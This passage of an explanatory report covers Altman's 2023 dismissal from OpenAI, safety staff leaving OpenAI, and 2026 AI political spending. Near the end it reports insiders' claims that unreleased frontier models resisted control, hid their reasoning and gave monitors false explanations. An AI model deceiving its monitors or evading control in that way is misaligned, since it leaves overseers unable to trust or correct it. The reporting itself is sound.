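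Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, confirmed most of these links but said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. He had also seen little of her or McCauley during 2023 before he told Toner about his problems with Altman. If effective altruists had organised the dismissal, he would probably have known more about them.

Toner's own views are better evidence. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever could not remember what she had criticised, but he remembered the praise for Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. The paper suggests that Toner thought Anthropic was handling AI more responsibly, a view many effective altruists held.

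It also led to a dispute about her place on the board. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed whether to ask Toner to leave, and that he supported the idea at least at one point. Weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman, so the four directors were hardly a stable faction. If Toner knew about those discussions, she also had a personal reason to want Altman removed.

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's sworn testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and she put it even more bluntly.

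Toner had a point, because OpenAI's mission does not require the company to survive, and its Charter already allowed for standing aside in favour of a trustworthy rival. Sutskever himself could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, though he thought November 2023 was definitely not such a case. But Toner was talking to people who had spent years building the company, and her argument was unlikely to persuade them to stay.

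The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach.

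Toner denied part of this after the transcript came out. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote, in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She and Sutskever agree that there was a call, but she disputed his recollection that directors other than him had supported a merger. Sutskever, unlike Toner, gave his account under oath, but he was describing other people's attitudes nearly two years later and hedged much of what he said.

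Even if Sutskever remembers the call correctly, it is weak evidence of why the directors dismissed Altman, because he dates it to one or two days after the dismissal. By then they urgently needed someone to run the company. They reportedly also offered the job to Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. If the directors had planned all along to give OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have asked about practical obstacles before dismissing Altman.

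Altman was not much of an accelerationist by the movement's standards either. Effective accelerationists thought the fear of extinction from AI was absurd, whereas Altman had taken it seriously in his February 2023 essay, which Toner and McCauley read in draft. He was probably keener on speed than Toner and McCauley were, since he wanted AGI early and was seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East that autumn to develop AI chips.

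### The case that the directors no longer trusted him

Most of the direct evidence about the directors' motives concerns Altman's honesty. Toner testified by video in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she said a starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns.

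After some of these discussions, one or more of the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots. D'Angelo had no known role in effective altruism. His part in the removal is hard to reconcile with the theory of an effective altruist coup, since the directors could not have removed Altman without him and Altman later accepted him on the new board.

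Sutskever wrote on the first page of a 52-page memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He told the lawyers that he had thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

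The episodes that the lawyers raised with him were mostly about management, and he had learned of many of them from Murati:

| Sutskever's allegation | His source | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled Murati about whether a model needed a safety review | Murati | Hearsay when he wrote it; Murati has since testified to it |
| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience, at least in part | Sworn |
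| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Hearsay from one of the people involved |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating the executive Brad Lightcap | Hearsay at two removes, unchecked |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Hearsay, unchecked |

Another complaint in the memo behind the dismissal bears on the theory about Anthropic. Years earlier, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, and testified that Altman should have rejected them outright.

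The memo was poorly investigated. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. He did not speak to Lightcap, to the lawyer Jason Kwon or to Diane Yoon, who had been at some of the meetings he described. When Eddy asked him why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to other colleagues, but did not know whether anyone had. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", and that the directors rushed because they were inexperienced.

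These failings weaken the board's case against Altman, but they don't show that the directors had some other reason for dismissing him. The directors could have dismissed him because they believed he had lied, even if their evidence was weak.

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him. The reduced role can't have been his original reason for wanting Altman removed, since he had wanted that for at least a year, but it may have made him more willing to act once he had the votes.

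McCauley gave the jury a broader account, saying the board had "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and said that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) also reported this part of her testimony. Her account supports the explanation the board gave in 2023, though she has an obvious interest in defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat.

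Altman denies the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Molo told Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The only outside review of the dismissal agrees with the directors about their motive and with Altman about the remedy. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as Taylor explained in an update published by OpenAI (2023). Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

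- The dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.
- It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.
- The board's public statement gave an accurate account of its reasons.
- The directors acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

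The finding about the pace of development directly contradicts the common story. However, OpenAI did not publish the full review, and it had good reason to want safety ruled out as the cause because it depended on investors and customers. Other findings were less convenient for the company. The review found that the board's statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, was accurate. Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

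The summary leaves open whether the directors were right. Conduct that "did not mandate removal" might still have justified it, and nothing OpenAI released shows that the lawyers cleared Altman of lying.

### Honesty about safety

Some of the alleged lies were about safety, which makes the two explanations harder to separate than the summary suggests.

In 2023 OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before their release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism. She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

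Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what each man told her, but it does not establish whether the model skipped the review. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none, even if the model proved safe. But Schizer was assuming facts that Molo had promised to prove, and the jury never ruled on them because it found that Musk had sued too late.

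The release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, says the directors came to distrust Altman partly because of something he told them about safety approval in the winter of 2022. Toner said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

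She also said that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had sold access to language models for more than two years by then, and its managers may have seen a chat window as a minor addition. But the bylaw Altman proposed in 2015 would have required the board's consent to dangerous releases, and directors can't give or refuse consent if they learn of a release afterwards. (Toner's other example, that he had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, had nothing to do with safety.)

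The directors could worry about any of this without thinking that ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". If a chief executive misleads people about the review of a fairly harmless model, he may do the same with a dangerous one. This probably explains why WilmerHale ruled out product safety as the cause even though witnesses kept talking about safety reviews.

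It is also the most plausible way for effective altruism to have influenced the vote. A director who thinks AGI could kill everyone has more reason than most to insist on an honest chief executive, and may be less willing to give him another chance. This may have made Toner and McCauley stricter. But Sutskever, who was not part of their circle, also feared AGI, and D'Angelo voted for the removal too. An ordinary board might also have dismissed a chief executive it could not believe, although few would have done it so abruptly when the company was doing so well.

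### Why the board's power was not enough

The four directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote them, but the directors could not make anyone work for his replacement.

Many employees owned shares in OpenAI's commercial arm, and some were about to sell them in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. The independent directors owned no shares, which kept their judgement free of financial pressure, but they also had far less money to lose in a crisis than the people whose cooperation they needed.

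Microsoft then made it much easier for employees to leave. Normally, someone who quit OpenAI would lose a salary, a team and access to some of the largest computing clusters in the world. Now they could expect to do similar work for Altman at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. They would still have given up their OpenAI shares, but those would be worth little if everyone else left.

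Signing the letter was therefore fairly safe. The signers would have to resign only if the board refused to give in, and each signature made it harder for the board to refuse. Once most people had signed, anyone who held out risked being left at a company with almost no staff.

Employees also had reasons besides money to sign. Many liked Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds. McCauley and the other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff and telling them there had been "an evil coup", though this is hearsay. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. In the letter, 97% of the staff threatened to leave, but their signatures don't show how many acted out of loyalty, fear or concern for their shares.

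The directors also lost the support of the two insiders who had accused Altman of dishonesty and supplied the evidence. The three remaining directors would have had to defend the charge without them. Murati had provided most of the screenshots, but Fortune (2023) reported that she moved to rehire Altman after she became interim chief executive. Sutskever, who had put the case together, signed the letter on Monday. He testified that he signed it to try to save the company from destruction, and that he had not been worried about losing his shares that weekend. His lawyer would not let him say how much they were worth. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

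The directors could have refused to resign and let the staff go, which might seem consistent with Toner's argument that OpenAI's mission was more important than its survival. But the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, where Altman could have continued the same research for an ordinary company with no nonprofit to restrain it. A director who feared careless AI development would probably have found that worse than having Altman back under a new board. Microsoft's offer therefore weakened the directors' position even if they did not care about OpenAI's share price.

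The settlement removed both directors with ties to effective altruism. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Altman wrote at the end of November that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company, but Sutskever left within six months.

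## Safety staff inside OpenAI and why many left

People who worried about AI safety had been resigning from OpenAI for years when Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left more than three years earlier to start Anthropic. Sutskever had a vote on the nonprofit board until November 2023, but most people who worked on safety did not, so their influence depended on whether managers listened to them and how much their quitting would hurt the company.

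### The camps

Benjamin Mann, who worked on the language model GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic, recalled in a 2025 podcast interview that Sam Altman used to talk about OpenAI having safety, research and startup tribes that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong approach for a company whose whole mission was to make AGI safe and beneficial. If safety is one tribe's concern, managers can trade it off against what the other two want.

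In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao calls the first of these groups the "Safety clan" and reports that many of its members were early effective altruists. It lost some of its leaders to Anthropic, but new recruits replenished it after 2021. People on online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged others to take jobs at the big labs, especially those that seemed to need watchdogs, and OpenAI was one of the main targets.

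The recruits brought with them terms used by people who feared AI, including "hardware overhang", which appeared in OpenAI's research road map for 2021. Two years later, Altman used much the same idea to argue that AGI should come early.

By 2023 people in the industry were calling the camps "Doomers" and "Boomers", and some saw OpenAI as the place where they fought. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao said that "quasi-religious movements" had formed around the hope that AGI would solve every problem and the fear that it would kill everyone. She could not tell whether Altman shared these beliefs or just found them politically useful. Hao does not think AGI is a scientific idea, which may incline her to see faith on both sides. Dividing people into her camps also obscures how much they had in common. Amodei, the best-known member of the Safety clan,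 was also among the strongest believers in building bigger models.

Safety staff also made OpenAI faster because much of their research turned into products. Hao lists scaling laws (which predict how much better a model gets with more compute), code generation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that score well. Researchers developed the method to give an AI goals that are hard to write down, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant to use. According to Hao, many of the Doomers felt that Altman had twisted their work into the opposite of what they wanted. But this outcome was hard to avoid, since people are usually more willing to pay for a model that does what they want.

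### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote fairly convincing paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. So OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It cited its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

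OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

The full model stayed private for almost nine months. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers, including a group at Cornell University who asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's writing was rated only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, so there wasn't much reason to keep withholding the full model. OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

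By then the delay had lost much of its purpose. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the full model. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which a modest research budget could cover.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention. The decision did attract attention, and the absence of misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Still, safety staff had real influence on the decision. Amodei co-wrote the paper, and Jack Clark, the policy director, defended the staged release in public. But OpenAI had nothing to sell in February 2019 and no outside investors yet, so it lost some goodwill among researchers and almost no money by holding back the model.

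### Renting out GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI has never released it. In June the company began letting selected customers send text to GPT-3 on its computers and receive text back through an interface called an API. Customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021 and needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application.

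OpenAI gave three reasons for renting out GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The income would pay for research, few outsiders had the computers to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The third is a real advantage, since nobody can recall a model once it is on other people's machines. OpenAI used this power in September 2021, when it ended the programmer Jason Rohrer's access after he refused to add filters and monitoring to a chatbot service that one man had used to imitate his dead fiancée.

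This time the decision made sense on both safety and commercial grounds, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than the GPT-2 release. A company with no interest in safety would also have kept its most valuable model private and charged for access. OpenAI also made a large exception to its terms in September 2020, when it gave Microsoft, its main investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology.

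Keeping GPT-3 private probably delayed the release of similar models by other groups for longer than it had with GPT-2. Meta offered researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B, in May 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper. But the paper and the API had already shown the field that scaling up worked. People who wanted OpenAI to avoid starting a race might have preferred it to keep GPT-3 secret, but the safety staff did not get that.

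### Why Amodei and his colleagues left

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, writing that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic's founders included Clark and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI lost several of the people who had built its language models and argued about how to release them.

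Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that neither the Microsoft deal nor opposition to commercialisation was the reason his group left. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and said the disagreement was over how to handle such deals and commercialisation. In his view, it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he had said his group firmly believed that more compute would keep making models better, and that models needed alignment or safety work as well as scale.

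Hao puts more weight on distrust of Altman. By her account, Amodei and the other founders disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei also objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and to what he saw as Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, so that they discovered the truth too late. Amodei thought this fault, though familiar in ordinary executives, could endanger humanity in Altman's case.

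A less flattering account is that the split was about power. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and the *Wall Street Journal* described a personal feud between the two men. People who attribute the split to ambition can point out that Amodei became chief executive of his own lab.

These accounts are compatible. A person who thinks careless leaders could get everyone killed has a strong reason to want control of the research, and may sincerely feel that his rival is the careless one. Ambition doesn't explain much about why so many colleagues left with Amodei, because most of them were not going to run anything. Some may have followed him out of friendship. The best explanation is probably that the group no longer trusted Altman, and that this bothered them much more than it would have bothered other employees because they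 thought the stakes were so high.

The group's decision to found another frontier lab suggests that they did not simply want AI to develop more slowly. Their departure gave OpenAI a well-informed competitor. According to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an article by Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's leaders heard a rumour in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, which contributed to their decision to release ChatGPT quickly.

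### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then.

The team planned to build an AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. This would require people to supervise systems that might be more capable than they were. In December 2023 the team published an experiment that imitated the situation with existing models. A model of about GPT-2's ability labelled a set of language tasks, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than the model that had labelled its training data,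 and with some adjustments to the training it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The result was encouraging, but GPT-4 still did worse than it could with correct labels, and the experiment gave it no incentive to deceive the weaker model.

The 20% promise was generous but vague. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and gave the team 20,000 of them for four years. If its total then tripled every year, the team's share would be under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI could also have saved most of the computing power for the fourth year, when the team might need it for the automated researcher.

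The team apparently did not get even a modest version of this. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. His sources were anonymous, and some probably had grievances. By the time his report appeared, OpenAI had dissolved the team, with three years left to provide the rest.

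This decision is the best test in this section of what OpenAI's leaders valued. Making the promise brought good publicity and helped with recruiting, but keeping it would have been expensive, because chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers or train the next product. OpenAI could hardly have justified that expense by revenue alone.

### Leike's reasons and the exit agreements

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring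 and preparing for the effects of new models.

In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor he preferred, before the end of the month, but what he wrote about compute matches Kahn's report.

The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Departing staff had to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that his shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

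Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

These agreements make the earlier departures hard to interpret. An employee who left quietly in 2022 may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet about a serious one to protect a large sum of money. Friendly farewell messages are weak evidence for the same reason. One of the few available figures comes from Kokotajlo, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and by then had about 16. He did not think anyone had coordinated the decline, and described it as people individually giving up.

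### The AGI Readiness team and Rosie Campbell

In October 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, wrote when he left that OpenAI, the other frontier labs and the world were all unprepared. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish than he could have inside a company.

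Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team, gave the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit a first-hand account of the closure in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that the team had worried particularly about a small number of companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. During her years at OpenAI, she said, the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. Managers let members of the team look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work. (The newspaper's summary has her learning at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close too, but OpenAI had dissolved it in May.)

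On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute, like those Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Which side was right depends on what the mission is. The lawyers had the better argument about what it takes to build AGI, since OpenAI's founders had decided in 2017 that nobody could do it without billions of dollars' worth of computing. But the stated mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, whoever builds it, and a lab could contribute to that with research on safety and policy. Campbell was defending a version of OpenAI that its leaders had given up in 2017, seven years before she left.

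### Jacob Coxon and the fear of unreleased models

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he also criticised OpenAI. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Most of his three years at the two labs had therefore been at OpenAI.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and said this proved he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the technology's power. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His warning was therefore mostly a prediction, though he did say he had seen an occasionally excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing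 ahead.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he never called it fake. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. He and Coxon seem to disagree very little about the danger, so fear of extinction alone does not explain who leaves a lab.

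Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, thinks effective altruists organised the resignation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) gives three pieces of evidence:

- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.
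- 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has for years advised people to join AI labs and change them from within.

Goertzel admits that the exact sum is online gossip and that Coxon's fear seems sincere. If the details are right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he worked on it, but they don't show that anyone planned his resignation. Goertzel supposes that Coxon joined the labs to make them safer, but Coxon worked there on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability.

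SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the forum Free Republic, reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* an announcement by the news site Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm representing many AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires cited anonymous sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews at the time Coxon went public. If true, this would damage Coxon's credibility, because he had said he was not working with any third party. But someone whose post had reached 100 million people overnight might well accept help with media calls. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon did not foresee the reaction, which came after a year of AI breakthroughs and security incidents had made the public ready to listen.

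By November 2026, the worry had spread well beyond one researcher. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

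"Many" is imprecise, and two dozen anonymous sources could be a small minority at companies that employ thousands of people. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the report in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even when that was costly.

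Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab could also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, very few people could do anything with it, but holding back a model that does AI research might barely slow its developer down.

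### Did the departures make OpenAI faster?

OpenAI may have sped up because cautious people left and others stayed, which would make the company less cautious even if nobody changed their mind. Alternatively, OpenAI's leaders may have already chosen speed, and cautious people left because of it.

The order of events mostly favours the second explanation. OpenAI had created a company for investors, taken Microsoft's money and begun selling GPT-3 before Amodei left. ChatGPT was already a huge success when OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, and according to Kahn and Leike, the team was short of compute before its leaders resigned. Campbell left after losing her team.

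Departures would also have had a fairly small effect on the proportion of cautious staff, because OpenAI was growing so quickly. It had 55 employees in July 2017 and about 770 in November 2023. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 30 of them especially cautious, and hires 900 more, 10% of them cautious. Cautious employees would make up 12% of the larger company if all of the original 30 stayed and 9.3% if they all left. The choice of whom to hire would matter far more than the departures.

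But people like Amodei and Leike led teams, could ask for chips, and could tell Altman that a release was a mistake. A new recruit with the same opinions would not have had that authority. Later departures also followed the removal of two safety-minded directors in November 2023, which left employees with fewer people to take their objections to. Most likely, OpenAI's leaders turned towards products first, and each group that left in response made the next step in that direction easier.

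Internal records could test this:

| Record | If departures caused the change | If the change came first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for safety research | Falls after senior staff leave | Falls while they are still there |
| Time spent testing each model | Shortens after they leave | Shortens before they leave |
| Objections to releases | Managers hear fewer of them | Managers overrule more of them |
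| Exit interviews | People leave for unrelated reasons | People cite refused requests and lost arguments |

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed a set of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Those tests took place before Leike resigned, which suggests that OpenAI had reduced its testing before he left. However, GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing.

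The same records from Google DeepMind would also help, because it faced similar competition but didn't lose a founding group of safety researchers to a rival. If its testing times shrank as much as OpenAI's, competition would explain most of the change at both labs. If they shrank much less, the departures probably affected OpenAI more than one would expect from the number of people who left.

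## How the two labs entered American politics

In the 2026 midterm elections, people from OpenAI and Anthropic paid for opposing campaigns over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network that wanted light regulation. Anthropic and many of its employees backed a network that wanted stricter rules. Both networks worked through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

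### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, though its largest donors had given only about half of that by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) expected it to side with David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favoured a hands-off approach to the industry. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China to overtake the United States in AI or delay AI's benefits. Its main practical goal is a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

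Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. These three households provided more than 90% of the roughly $81 million that the whole network raised.

Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, calls himself an accelerationist. The committee's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, made the more conventional case that rapid development and light regulation were crucial for economic security and the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Their support for a single national standard is weak evidence of accelerationism, because any company that sells nationwide would prefer one set of rules, and those rules could be strict. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety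 PACs gain ground*, report that the group backed overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would have left AI companies with fewer rules than before.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, with three linked super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Public First Action said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million to one of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the same super PAC more than $2 million in total, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

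According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has stipulated that its money cannot go towards elections. This condition matters less than it might seem, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its remaining money on elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in a single quarter.

### The elections

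The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Fortune (2026) reports $19 million from all the groups on his side.

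Bores lost the nomination to Micah Lasher, who told both AI companies that night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated its chosen opponent, but Lasher held much the same opinions on AI as Bores. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The general election in November went badly for candidates of both networks:

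| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4 million to $5 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; the Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, then spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
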